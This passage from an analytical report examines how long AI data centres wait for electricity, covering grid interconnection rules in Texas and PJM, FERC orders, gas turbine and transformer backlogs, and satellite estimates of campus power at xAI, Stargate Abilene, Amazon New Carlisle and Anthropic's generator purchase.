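Developers were disputing some of these decisions, so the totals will change, and a project left out of the first group may still be real. But the top tier holds only 13% of the power in the table, close to the 12% of national requests that Wood Mackenzie counts as firm. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Even the top tier would add demand equal to nearly three-quarters of the state's record.

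The National Law Review found no sign, as of 28 November, that ERCOT had resumed approving connections, although many people thought Texas had lifted its freeze because the environmental agency was issuing permits again by 16 November. ERCOT is due to report on the audit by 10 December, and the utility commission plans to discuss the findings on 17 December. A finished data centre that missed approval in early August has therefore gone without grid power for almost four months, and more electricity supply, turbines or transformers would not have shortened the wait. If it housed 100,000 H100s and was otherwise ready, it would have lost about $700 million in rent at the price that Newkirk and colleagues use.

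Texas is also writing permanent rules. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, required regulators to set terms for large users, and in November 2026 the commission's staff proposed a standard contract. The customer would pay the full cost of its connection and a nonrefundable contribution to work on the transmission grid. Its minimum bill would depend on the peak demand in its contract. In some circumstances ERCOT could reassign capacity that a customer had reserved, which would make it harder to hold capacity without building. Comments on the draft close on 14 December.

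### The 55 months

Articles about AI and electricity often cite a 55-month wait for a grid connection. That is the median for American power plants completed in 2023, which Works in Progress compares with less than 20 months in 2005. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which tracks power plant queues, now puts the median at five years for projects that came online in 2025.

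Like the waits in Newkirk and colleagues' model, these figures come from completed power plants, so they do not measure how long a data centre waits. They cover the time from a plant's request to the day it starts selling electricity, including the time its owner took to find buyers and build it.

For data centres, the wait for power in individual cases ranges from about three years for Piketon to six or more for AEP Ohio's first group, and the regional estimates in the opening section range from two years to ten. Kathryn Burke of the insurance broker Marsh says that companies typically ask for power within two years. She predicts that 50–60% of data-centre projects will miss their target of one to two years. Marsh sells insurance to such projects.

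The consultant Rob Gramlich told Osmonbekov that utilities generally refuse customers they cannot serve reliably. During a shortage, new data centres wait or accept a provisional connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained, so the shortage does not cause blackouts.

### Faster studies and federal rules

In the United States, the federal government and the states each hold part of the power to change these procedures. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, while each state decides where large users may build and how utilities serve and charge them. ERCOT's grid lies largely outside FERC's authority.

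On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority either to justify their rules for large users or to propose better ones. It wanted clearer application procedures, protection for other customers against the cost of upgrades, and rules for data centres located beside power plants. It also asked for services suited to flexible users and joint studies of data centres and the plants that supply them. Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to deal with these concerns (quoted in Howland (2026), *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

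PJM had already written its own plan, under which large new users that did not bring matching generation would lose power first in a shortage. In October FERC rejected most of it, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM kept only a registry of large users. Commissioner David Rosner agreed that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but said that state regulators must write that rule, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

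On 16 November PJM proposed another plan to regulators to cut wait times. It would study power plants, transmission lines and large users together instead of separately. This would cut the study period from two years to 12 months, The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times* reports. Power plants now go through three complete studies of how new projects would affect the grid. A shorter screening stage and one full study would replace them. PJM also expects a combined study to show which upgrades each data centre makes necessary, so that states and utilities could bill the company responsible.

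The plan offers data centres an earlier connection if they agree to cut their use when told. PJM would no longer impose this on every large user without its own generation, which may help the plan survive where the earlier one failed. A user on these services must respond within five minutes. It would lose the service for 120 days after one failure and permanently after a second, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary.

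The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told PJM's board in October that a combined process might be more complicated and delay plants and data centres even longer. For example, if a power plant withdrew, engineers might have to repeat the calculations for a data centre that was counting on it. The coalition's members might also have to pay more for upgrades, which gives them another reason to object, but PJM has not yet run the process and cannot show that the coalition is wrong.

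A faster study brings power sooner only if the study is the last step a site is waiting for. AEP Ohio's customers would still have to wait for their line. PJM's spokesman acknowledged this limit when he said that the speed of studies was the factor PJM's planners could influence. For sites near lines with spare capacity, finishing the study a year sooner could bring power a year earlier.

The change will also come too late for data centres that companies want to open soon. PJM asked FERC to rule within 120 days, by mid-March 2027, but expects to accept the first applications only in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). Twelve months of study would follow, so construction would not begin until at least late 2028.

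The other five operators have filed proposals too, and a developer will face different rules in each region. New England's operator would require customers who want firm service to bring new power supply. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers part of the central United States, would cap other customers' share of the upgrades for any one connection at $25 million and charge the data centre the rest for up to 40 years. California would leave local utilities in charge of connections. The old procedures remain in force until FERC rules on these filings.

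## Order books and lead times for turbines, transformers and new power plants

Even with faster studies, a site still has to wait for its equipment. A utility needs transformers and circuit breakers before it can serve a new data centre, and a company that burns gas instead of using the grid needs turbines. Few factories make this equipment, and buyers now book the factories' output years ahead.

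### Gas turbines

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. Mitsubishi Heavy calculates that world demand in 2025 was the highest since 2000 and expects it to exceed 100 GW again in 2026, according to ITHome's *三菱重工：美国 AI 数据中心需求推动燃气轮机订单创新高* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview in the newspaper *Nikkei*. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together build about 35 GW a year.

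Manufacturers take firm orders and also sell slot reservations, which hold a place in a factory's future schedule until the customer decides whether to order. GE Vernova's firm orders and reservations totalled 55 GW in mid-2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) and 122 GW by September 2026 (Boursorama, *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats*, 2026). The table's other figures come from MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026), Turbomachinery Magazine (2026), Utility Dive, S&P Global and ITHome.

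| Maker | Orders | Delivery slots | Output and expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 122 GW including reservations, September 2026 | Selling 2030, 2031 and some of 2032 | About 20 GW a year, rising to 30 GW by 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW of firm orders, June 2026 | Full until fiscal 2028; 2029 and 2030 filling quickly | 15–16 GW in fiscal 2026; has added capacity for about 30 medium-sized turbines since 2025 |
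| Mitsubishi Heavy | Record backlog, September 2026 | 2029 and 2030 very tight | Twice its fiscal 2024 capacity for large turbines by fiscal 2030 |

Siemens Energy's firm orders equal about four and a half years of its current output. GE Vernova expects to have at least 150 GW under contract by the end of 2027, which its chief executive, Scott Strazik, says would mean it was sold out through 2032. Even at 30 GW a year, 150 GW would take five years to produce, which supports his claim.

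Buyers used to be able to avoid this queue by ordering small turbines. Epoch AI's 2025 essay gave 18 to 24 months from order to operation for some of them, but in September 2026 the chairman of Kawasaki Heavy Industries told *Nikkei* that the company's orders for small and medium turbines stretched about five years ahead. Other manufacturers may still deliver sooner.

Turbine prices have risen much less than waiting times. GE Vernova charges 10–20% more for new gas contracts than it did at the end of 2025, and Mitsubishi Heavy's prices rose about 20% in a year. The cost of a whole gas plant has risen faster. John Ketchum, chief executive of the power company NextEra, said in early 2025 that a gas plant like one his company built for $785 per kilowatt in 2022 would by then cost $2,400 per kilowatt. At that price, a 1 GW plant would cost $2.4 billion, about 5% of the $44 billion that Epoch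 AI estimates for a gigawatt of AI data centre.

### Why makers expand cautiously

Turbine makers have lost heavily by counting on a boom to last. American developers rushed to order gas plants around 2000, and orders then collapsed. Demand again fell short of the makers' expectations in the 2010s. In late 2017 Siemens announced about 6,900 job cuts, mainly in its power businesses, and General Electric announced 12,000 in its power business. A factory extension that opens in 2029 needs orders well into the 2030s to pay for itself, and nobody knows how many data centres will be opening then.

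Mitsubishi Heavy is expanding cautiously. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eisaku Ito, said it would double its turbine capacity in two years while staying "as lean as possible". Takahashi, Oda and Inajima (2025), in *Mitsubishi Heavy to double gas turbine capacity as global demand surges*, report that boom-and-bust cycles make long-term investment risky and that the cost of making turbines had nearly doubled in a few years. A year later the company was aiming to double its capacity for large turbines by fiscal 2030, which looks like a delay of about three years, although the two targets may not count the same machines. It had reorganised more than a thousand processes at its Takasago works and hoped to raise output by 30% with little new investment, according to ServerNews' *Mitsubishi Heavy Industries модернизирует производство газовых турбин*.

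Turbine makers have the money to expand. GE Vernova had nearly $17 billion in cash in September 2026, and its board doubled its share buyback programme to $20 billion. Siemens Energy plans another €9 billion of buybacks by 2030, according to *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı* (2026). Strazik says that GE Vernova needs no further capital to meet current demand, though he does not treat 30 GW a year as a ceiling. Scarcity also lets the makers raise prices, so they have little reason to hurry. Even if they spent more, the extra turbines would take years to arrive. GE Vernova will have installed about 80% of the machinery for its expansion by the end of 2027, and new machines typically need another six to twelve months to reach their planned output.

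### Transformers and circuit breakers

Transformers have become harder to get, and so have circuit breakers, which cut the current when a fault occurs. In a Wood Mackenzie survey from the second quarter of 2025, waits averaged 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers, which raise the voltage at a power plant. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* reports these figures and a 77% rise in power-transformer prices since 2019.

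Later reports give longer waits. pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC of up to four years for high-capacity units. National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* cites a July 2026 review by the lender CoBank, which found that lead times for some grid equipment had risen from less than a year to three or four years. These are the longest waits, whereas Wood Mackenzie's figures are averages, so the comparison does not show that the typical wait has grown since 2025.

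There is less evidence on lead times for breakers. Jeff Gulach of National Grid Ventures told a conference in June 2026 that his latest 345-kilovolt breaker came with a four-year wait, according to the trade magazine POWER, but this was a single purchase.

American demand for generator step-up transformers nearly quadrupled between 2019 and 2025, and demand for substation transformers more than doubled. Supply should start to improve around 2028, when Hitachi Energy plans to open a plant in South Boston, Virginia, and GE Vernova expects much higher output from the transformer factories it bought in February 2026. But transformer cores need a special grade of steel that only one American company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes, so the new factories will have to share its output or import the steel.

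Some brokers deny that the shortage is real and blame the way utilities and developers buy. Brokers make money by finding equipment elsewhere, so they have reason to favour this explanation, but Gulach's experience partly supports it. He described buyers who stopped watching their orders and found that the manufacturer or distributor had sold their production slots to someone else. He also still sees projects with 300 engineers and a procurement team of three.

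Buyers who secure equipment early can make it harder for others to get. Developers have begun paying a premium for transformer production slots before choosing a site. QTS, a data-centre builder, keeps about $18 billion of materials in stock, including utility-scale transformers and breakers that it can give to a utility to get its sites connected sooner.

### Electricians and line workers

At the same conference, Matt Pistner, who runs the wholesale business of the power company NRG, said that everyone had been talking about turbines a year earlier, but he now worries more about finding people to install them. Between 20% and 30% of the welders, electricians and other workers in NRG's critical trades will be eligible to retire within five years, and newer crews make more mistakes that others have to correct.

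POWER's *Bridging the Gap* cites a US Department of Energy report in which 89% of construction employers working on transmission, distribution and storage had at least some difficulty hiring. Employers in many trades would probably say the same, so a Goldman Sachs estimate is more useful for judging the size of the problem. Goldman Sachs estimates that the United States needs to raise active apprenticeships in transmission and distribution from 45,000 in 2024 to 65,000 a year, not counting replacements for workers who retire. An electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years, so people who start in 2027 will usually qualify in 2031 or 2032.

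Data centres also compete for the workers who build their power supply. Some QTS campuses may need 5,000 workers for five years. A rich company can attract crews by paying more, but many will come from other projects, including power plants and transmission lines. Repeating a design is one way to get more from the same workforce. The utility Entergy Louisiana has about 26 turbines available and plans to build the same plant repeatedly, which would give its skilled workers five to ten years of steady work.

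### How long each source of power takes

Simple-cycle gas plants use only a gas turbine and lose the heat in its exhaust. Combined-cycle plants use that heat to make steam for a second turbine, so they burn less fuel per unit of electricity but take longer to build.

| Source | Time to power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, off the grid | About 2 years | Newkirk and colleagues' assumption |
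| Simple-cycle gas | About 1 year after the turbines arrive | Newkirk and colleagues' assumption |
| Combined-cycle gas | 3 to 4 years from the turbine contract | O Mon 3 in Vietnam, contracted in November 2026 for completion in 2030 |
| Restarted reactor | About 3 years from a deal with a buyer | Owners' plans for Crane and Duane Arnold |
| Small modular reactor | About 5½ years from approval to build | Plan for Darlington, Ontario |
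| Long transmission line | 5 to 10 years | Song and colleagues' range; about 6 years for AEP Ohio's line |

O Mon 3 will produce 1,155 MW from two Mitsubishi gas turbines and their steam plant, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Mitsubishi Power to supply two M701JAC gas turbines to O Mon 3*. The plant's schedule suggests that a buyer can still get large turbines in time for 2030, unless the builders reserved these two earlier. A buyer who takes a GE Vernova slot for 2032 will wait much longer than the table implies.

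Restarting a closed reactor is faster than building a new one, but few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. The next table shows the status of the three American projects at the end of 2025.

| Reactor | Output | Owner | Buyer | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 800 MW | Holtec | Two electricity cooperatives, Wolverine and Hoosier | Holtec had regulators' permission to load fuel but missed its target of restarting in 2025 |
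| Crane, Pennsylvania (formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1) | 835 MW | Constellation | Microsoft, for 20 years | Planned for 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | NextEra | Google, for 25 years | Planned for early 2029 |

Together they would supply about 2.25 GW, and Palisades' output goes to cooperatives that serve ordinary customers. Small modular reactors, which are built largely from factory-made parts and typically produce up to about 300 MW each, will come later. Ontario approved the first of four at Darlington in May 2025 and aims to finish it by the end of 2030. Google agreed in 2024 to buy power from reactors that Kairos Power plans to build, the first by 2030 and 500 MW in all by 2035. First-of-a-kind reactors have often run years late, so these dates are probably optimistic.

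### A 1 GW site ordered in December 2026

Suppose a company decides in December 2026 to build a 1 GW data centre with its own simple-cycle gas plant and no grid connection. It orders all the long-lead equipment at once and gets turbines in mid-2030, within the range of delivery dates GE Vernova is now selling. The wait for transformers is Wood Mackenzie's average, and the wait for breakers is Gulach's four years. The year for the site and permits and the three months for installing electrical equipment are rough assumptions.

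| Step | Starts (month) | Takes (months) | Ends (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the site, design it and get permits | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Construct the buildings | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Wait for transformers, then install them | 0 | 33 + 3 | 36 |
| Wait for breakers, then install them | 0 | 48 + 3 | 51 |
| Wait for gas turbines | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Install and test the gas plant | 42 | 12 | 54 |
| Install servers, timed to match the power | 42 | 12 | 54 |

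The finish date is June 2031 because the gas plant cannot be finished until a year after its turbines arrive. The buildings are ready 18 months earlier. Equipment orders run in parallel with the site work, so faster construction would not bring the finish date forward.

If the company buys another customer's turbine slot for mid-2028, the plant could be ready two years sooner, but the site would still have to wait until month 51 for breakers, so the company would save only three months. If it also found breakers in stock, the site could open in December 2029, once the buildings and transformers were ready. A company therefore has to secure every long-lead item, and paying a high premium for just one may save little time.

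A grid connection as slow as AEP Ohio's would not supply the site until about the end of 2032. A solar plant with batteries could be ready before the buildings, but with the same proportions as Newkirk and colleagues' design for southern California, it would need nearly 7 GW of panels, about a sixth of what the United States installed in 2024.

Most large sites combine these sources or start with part of their load, so they can open in stages. Some companies also ordered equipment long before they announced a project. Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed a 20-year contract to supply Microsoft, according to *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Microsoft's wait after signing will therefore be shorter than the factory's lead time.

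### How many reserved turbines will run

A factory that has sold its output through 2030 cannot deliver a new order in 2029 unless another customer gives up a place. Order books are therefore solid evidence of physical delays. It is harder to infer from them how much power AI companies will use, because the totals cover every kind of customer worldwide, including Vietnam's national energy company and utilities replacing turbines that are decades old.

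Reservations are weaker commitments than firm orders. GE Vernova had 62 GW under contract in September 2025, of which 33 GW was reservations, according to Utility Dive's *GE Vernova bullish on electrical infrastructure as turbine backlog grows* (2025). It expects to have 150 GW under contract at the end of 2027, of which up to 60 GW would be reservations. Siemens Energy expects to turn its reservations into firm orders within six to twelve months on average.

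Buyers have good reason to reserve more turbines than they need, because a year's delay costs a data-centre owner far more than a turbine does, and the holder of an unused slot can sometimes sell it. Demand is also hard to predict so far ahead. Jason Altobelli, who handles energy partnerships at Google, says the company signs 20- to 30-year agreements for sites that will host products that do not yet exist, and that its forecasts become much less certain beyond five years. Some turbine reservations may therefore be duplicates, as some grid requests are, but nobody has published a count.

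Large payments make an order more credible. GE Vernova has a contract to supply slightly less than 8 GW of turbines to one site in Ohio for SoftBank, the Japanese investment group whose subsidiary SB Energy is developing the Piketon campus. GE Vernova has already collected more than half the price, although shipments will not rise much until 2028 and 2029. If SoftBank cancelled, other buyers could compete for turbines equal to about 40% of GE Vernova's current yearly output.

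## Satellite images and site records: how quickly AI campuses got power

Outsiders study satellite images, permits and utility filings to learn what companies have built and when it got electricity, because orders and contracts record what companies intend to build. An AI campus is hard to hide because its cooling equipment usually stands outdoors and its generators need an air permit. Several of the largest campuses began computing within about 18 months of their announcement, while AEP Ohio was telling applicants to wait until the 2030s.

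### Estimating power from fans, permits and chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how Epoch builds its public database of AI data centres. Researchers find candidate sites through news reports, company statements and maps, then look for cooling units, a row of diesel generators and a substation. They use a series of images to estimate when crews cleared the land, finished the roofs and installed the cooling.

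Because the electricity ends up as heat, the size of the cooling system reveals roughly how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then turn cooling into electricity:

computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

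site power = computing power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the PUE at the site's highest power draw. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other owners unless it has better information.

At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow, which converts to 212 MW by the industry's usual rules. With an illustrative overhead factor of 1.1, the computers could draw 191 MW and the whole site about 230 MW.

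Permits and company statements help check these estimates. An air permit lists the backup generators, whose combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly have much less. The transformers in a substation limit what a site can take from the grid, though utilities often install a spare. If a company reveals its chip count, Epoch AI can estimate power demand without relying on the cooling equipment. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI based one estimate on images, connected turbines and Elon Musk's statement that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs were operational. At 1.2 kW per GPU and Epoch AI's factor of 1.74, the GPUs and other computing equipment would need 230 MW, and the whole site would need about 320 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4.

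Epoch AI trusts chip counts more than cooling as a guide to a site's power, but companies rarely publish chip counts. Where another figure was available, the cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. This check makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had already tuned the model on the same data. It expects 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site listed at 500 MW probably has between 360 and 700 MW.

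Mistaking the type of equipment causes larger errors. When Epoch AI treated the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as evaporative towers, its model gave 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. The model cannot handle Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI publishes its calculations but not detailed instructions for reading the images, which makes its work harder for others to repeat. SemiAnalysis sells a similar model and does not publish it.

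These methods estimate how much power a site could draw with its equipment running. They cannot show whether the halls are full of chips or whether the chips are in use.

### Ninety-three sites and a ranking

The IEA also uses satellites to track construction at 93 purpose-built AI data centres, whose "inferred potential capacity" grew tenfold in two years to 17 GW in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Tom's Hardware gives the starting figure as under 2 GW. The sites should reach about 50 GW when complete.

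The industry added 15 GW in two years, so it was clearly able to get power. The tenfold growth rate is less informative, because the IEA chose sites that are now being built or expanded, and most of those barely existed two years ago. AI's total power use grew more slowly. At the 64% annual growth rate in EPRI's chip counts, it would have risen about 2.7-fold over the same period.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating data centre by power capacity, at about 946 MW.

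In May, Tech Jacks Solutions reported from the same database that Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, was the largest, at 1.1 GW. A site does not normally lose capacity in four months, so Epoch AI may have cut its estimate for New Carlisle by at least 14%, or the May figure may have included buildings that were not yet running. Either way, the order of the top few sites is less certain than it appears.

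### How three companies' campuses got their power

In June 2024 xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, announced that it would turn an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus. By early September, according to Elon Musk, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips were running there. The local utility could not deliver enough power that quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The IEA, apparently describing this site, puts their capacity at more than 400 MW. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal company that generates the region's power, approved a 150 MW supply in November 2024, which began in May 2025. xAI then cut back the turbines and kept 150 MW of batteries as backup. Without the turbines, the cluster would have sat mostly idle for about eight months, losing about $1.4 billion in rent at the price Newkirk and colleagues use.

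xAI ran those turbines for about a year without an air permit. The county health department regarded them as temporary equipment that needed none for up to 364 days. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, argued that federal clean-air law required permits from the start. In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines, fewer than half of the 35 that the group had counted in aerial photographs.

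Colossus 2 is a few miles away and straddles the border with Mississippi. xAI bought a warehouse for it in March 2025 and put generators in Southaven, on the Mississippi side. They include eight General Electric jet engines converted to burn gas, each able to produce up to 50 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. The Southern Environmental Law Center is challenging the permits there too. In January 2026 Musk said Colossus 2 was the world's first gigawatt training cluster, but Epoch AI's researchers could find cooling for only about 350 MW. Eight months later they still estimated its capacity at slightly below a gigawatt.

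The developer Crusoe began building the campus in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024, seven months before OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate programme, which now includes the site. The finished campus will cost about $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and will need as much electricity as the population of Seattle uses. Crusoe planned to power the first two of the campus's eight buildings in the first half of 2025 and reported them in operation at the end of September, about three months late.

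Abilene has a grid connection and its own gas turbines. Tom's Hardware reports that Crusoe acquired 29 jet-derived turbines from GE Vernova with a combined rating of 986 MW. Epoch AI compared six estimates of the site's power, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW, or about 1.2 GW for all eight buildings. Crusoe aimed to finish them by mid-2026. If Colossus 2 was the largest operating site in September, Abilene had at most six buildings running by then, so its full capacity was late as well.

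Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, took its power from the grid. Amazon announced an $11 billion investment in the state in April 2024, and in October 2025 it said that nearly half a million of its Trainium2 chips were working at the campus for Anthropic. The supplier, Indiana Michigan Power, belongs to the same group as AEP Ohio, whose applicants wait far longer, so the condition of the local grid seems to matter far more than which company runs it. Amazon must have talked to the utility before the announcement, so the full wait was longer than these dates suggest.

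| Site | Public start | First large-scale computing | Size reached | Main source of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, Memphis | June 2024 | September 2024 | 100,000 H100s at opening, later expanded | Mobile gas turbines, then the grid |
| Colossus 2, Memphis and Southaven | March 2025 | By January 2026 | About 946 MW in September 2026 | On-site gas turbines |
| Stargate, Abilene | June 2024 | September 2025 | Below its planned 1.2 GW in September 2026 | Grid and on-site gas turbines |
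| New Carlisle | April 2024 | October 2025 | Up to 1.1 GW in May 2026 | Grid |

xAI opened fastest, in three months for Colossus and about ten for Colossus 2, by reusing buildings and bringing its own generators. Amazon and Crusoe started with open land and took 15 to 18 months.

### Running a campus on gas

To avoid the queue for large turbines, data-centre builders have turned to smaller generators. Aeroderivative turbines are adapted jet engines that produce roughly 30 to 50 MW each and arrive largely assembled. Gas engines work like lorry engines and are smaller still. Fuel cells make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it, and the IEA notes that developers choose them where noise and air pollution limits are strict. Southaven's residents have complained about noise from xAI's turbines. Burning gas also produces nitrogen oxides, which form smog, so turbines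 need an air permit whether they are the main supply or the backup.

Small machines also have an advantage in reliability. The IEA says that a gas turbine is available to run 85% to 95% of the year, after allowing for breakdowns and maintenance, while data centres aim for power at least 99.999% of the time. Suppose a 1 GW campus has exactly twenty 50 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time. The chance that all twenty work at once is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the campus would be short of full power for most of the year. If it bought six spare turbines, bringing its total capacity to 1.3 GW, at least twenty would work in all but about two hours a year, assuming breakdowns are independent.

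The IEA calculates that sites need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators for each gigawatt of demand. Lowering generator availability from 95% to 85% raises the capacity needed by 25% to 45%. Spare turbines do not help if the gas pipeline fails, because all the turbines stop at once, so some sites also need diesel generators or stored liquid fuel.

Idle spare turbines make on-site power expensive. With gas at about $4 per million British thermal units, a low American price, and turbines available 85% of the time, the IEA puts the cost at 18 to 22 cents per kilowatt-hour. Industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as 6 cents for grid power. For the 100,000-GPU cluster from the cost models, which draws 104 MW on average, paying 20 cents instead of 6 adds about $128 million a year, less than one month's lost rent. In Europe, where gas costs about three times as much, on-site power would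 cost 19 to 30 cents, which helps explain why nearly all these projects are American.

Turbines also respond too slowly to follow the swings in demand from AI training. In one case the IEA cites, demand from a block of training computers rose from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. An aeroderivative turbine that is already running can raise its output by about half its capacity each minute, so a 34 MW machine would need around 85 seconds to supply the extra 24 MW. A battery can cover the gap. It must deliver 24 MW at first, but only about 0.3 MWh in total, because its output falls as the turbine catches up. The IEA expects battery storage at data centres, not counting uninterruptible power supplies, to grow from about 5 GW in 2025 to 20–25 GW in 2030.

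Most owners still want a grid connection eventually. Epoch AI says that even a site with its own power plant will almost always get one, and Colossus did within a year. The on-site generators can then serve as backup or supply the grid when it is short of power. But some will stay in regular use if the campus has grown to need more power than the grid offers.

### Anthropic's generators

On 8 November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators. The newspaper cited a person familiar with the deal, which dated from late September, but Reuters could not verify the report, according to its story on CNA, *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*. Anthropic and the seller, a Texas equipment supplier called OnePWR Solutions, declined to comment to the *Financial Times*, according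 to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Buys Power For AI Data Centres In $3.4 Billion Deal*.

Reuters and Bloomberg both describe the machines OnePWR had ordered from Caterpillar as heavy-duty generators, though some headlines called them turbines. They may well be gas engines. Tom's Hardware says OnePWR placed the orders about two years earlier and needed more financing. It also says the generators were already in use, which is hard to reconcile with an unfilled order. Anthropic had at first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, but took over the orders instead.

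The price is $2,000 per kilowatt, which also covers some capacity to engineer and install the plant. The IEA assumes $1,450 to $2,500 per kilowatt for gas turbines, depending on their size, so Anthropic does not seem to have paid an extreme premium to skip the queue. With the spare capacity the IEA allows for, 1.7 GW of generators would reliably supply a campus of 1.0 to 1.3 GW. Epoch AI now estimates that a data centre costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of site power, so the generators are roughly a tenth of the total cost. Neither Anthropic nor OnePWR has announced where or when the generators will run.

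### Why builders chose gas

Newkirk and colleagues calculate that solar panels with batteries beat gas in most of the country, yet Musk, Crusoe and now apparently Anthropic all bought machines that burn gas. A large part of the explanation is that the model assumes a three-year wait for turbines. xAI got its first turbines in months because it used mobile units that already existed. In July 2026 SpaceX bought APR Energy, whose fleet of trailer-mounted generators can produce more than 1 GW. Anthropic took over orders that were already two years old. The model includes none of these shortcuts, which would have favoured gas.

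The modelled solar farms also leave a site without power for about 88 hours a year, whereas an operator that insists on 99.999% reliability accepts about five minutes. A company that has promised its customers that level of reliability would have to add generators to the solar farm.

Solar also needs a lot of land. A 150 MW site with the same proportions as the model's southern California design would need about 1 GW of panels, and xAI was working in a disused factory in an industrial part of Memphis. Trailer-mounted turbines fit on the site and can move to another one when the grid connection arrives, while a solar farm has to stay in the same place for decades to earn back its cost.

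These advantages are shrinking. Existing fleets and resold orders are limited, so more buyers will have to join the queue for new turbines. Solar looks better for a company starting in late 2026 than it did for xAI in 2024. Even so, TRT Haber reports that in August 2026 the IEA counted about 180 GW of planned gas plants linked to American data centres, compared with 11 GW in Canada and 4 GW in the rest of the world.

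### Planned plants and finished ones

Few of those plants exist yet. The IEA used satellite images to track 63 planned on-site power plants, with a total capacity of 50 GW, for a year. It chose them from a list of plans instead of a list of buildings, so its sample includes projects that made no progress.

| Stage | Share of capacity, February 2025 | Share of capacity, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
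| Construction not started | Nearly 90% | 75% |
| Site preparation | 1% | 10% |
| Structures visible | 6% | 11% |
| Complete or nearly so | 5% | 5% |

About 7 GW of capacity moved beyond the planning stage during the year, but the completed share did not grow. If developers started work on another 7 GW each year, they would take about five years to start on the remaining 37 GW. The pace may well increase as turbines arrive. Even so, the IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants at the world's data centres by 2030, although developers had plans for over 100 GW. After allowing for spare machines, those plants would meet 9 to 20 GW of demand. In the United States they would cover 6% to 13% of the growth in data-centre capacity, and the grid would supply most of the rest.

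The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. But Epoch AI adds a planned site to its database only after construction has started, and only if the site has a significant chance of being finished. Developers who cannot get power usually do not start construction, so the database leaves out the longest waits.

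Suppose ten companies get power in 18 months and ten others must wait six years for a transmission line. An observer who looks at finished sites after three years will find only the first ten, and may conclude that power is quick to get. The 36 sites in AEP Ohio's first study group are much like the ten still waiting. Most will not appear in any satellite count of operating campuses before 2031, and those whose developers declined to sign may never appear.

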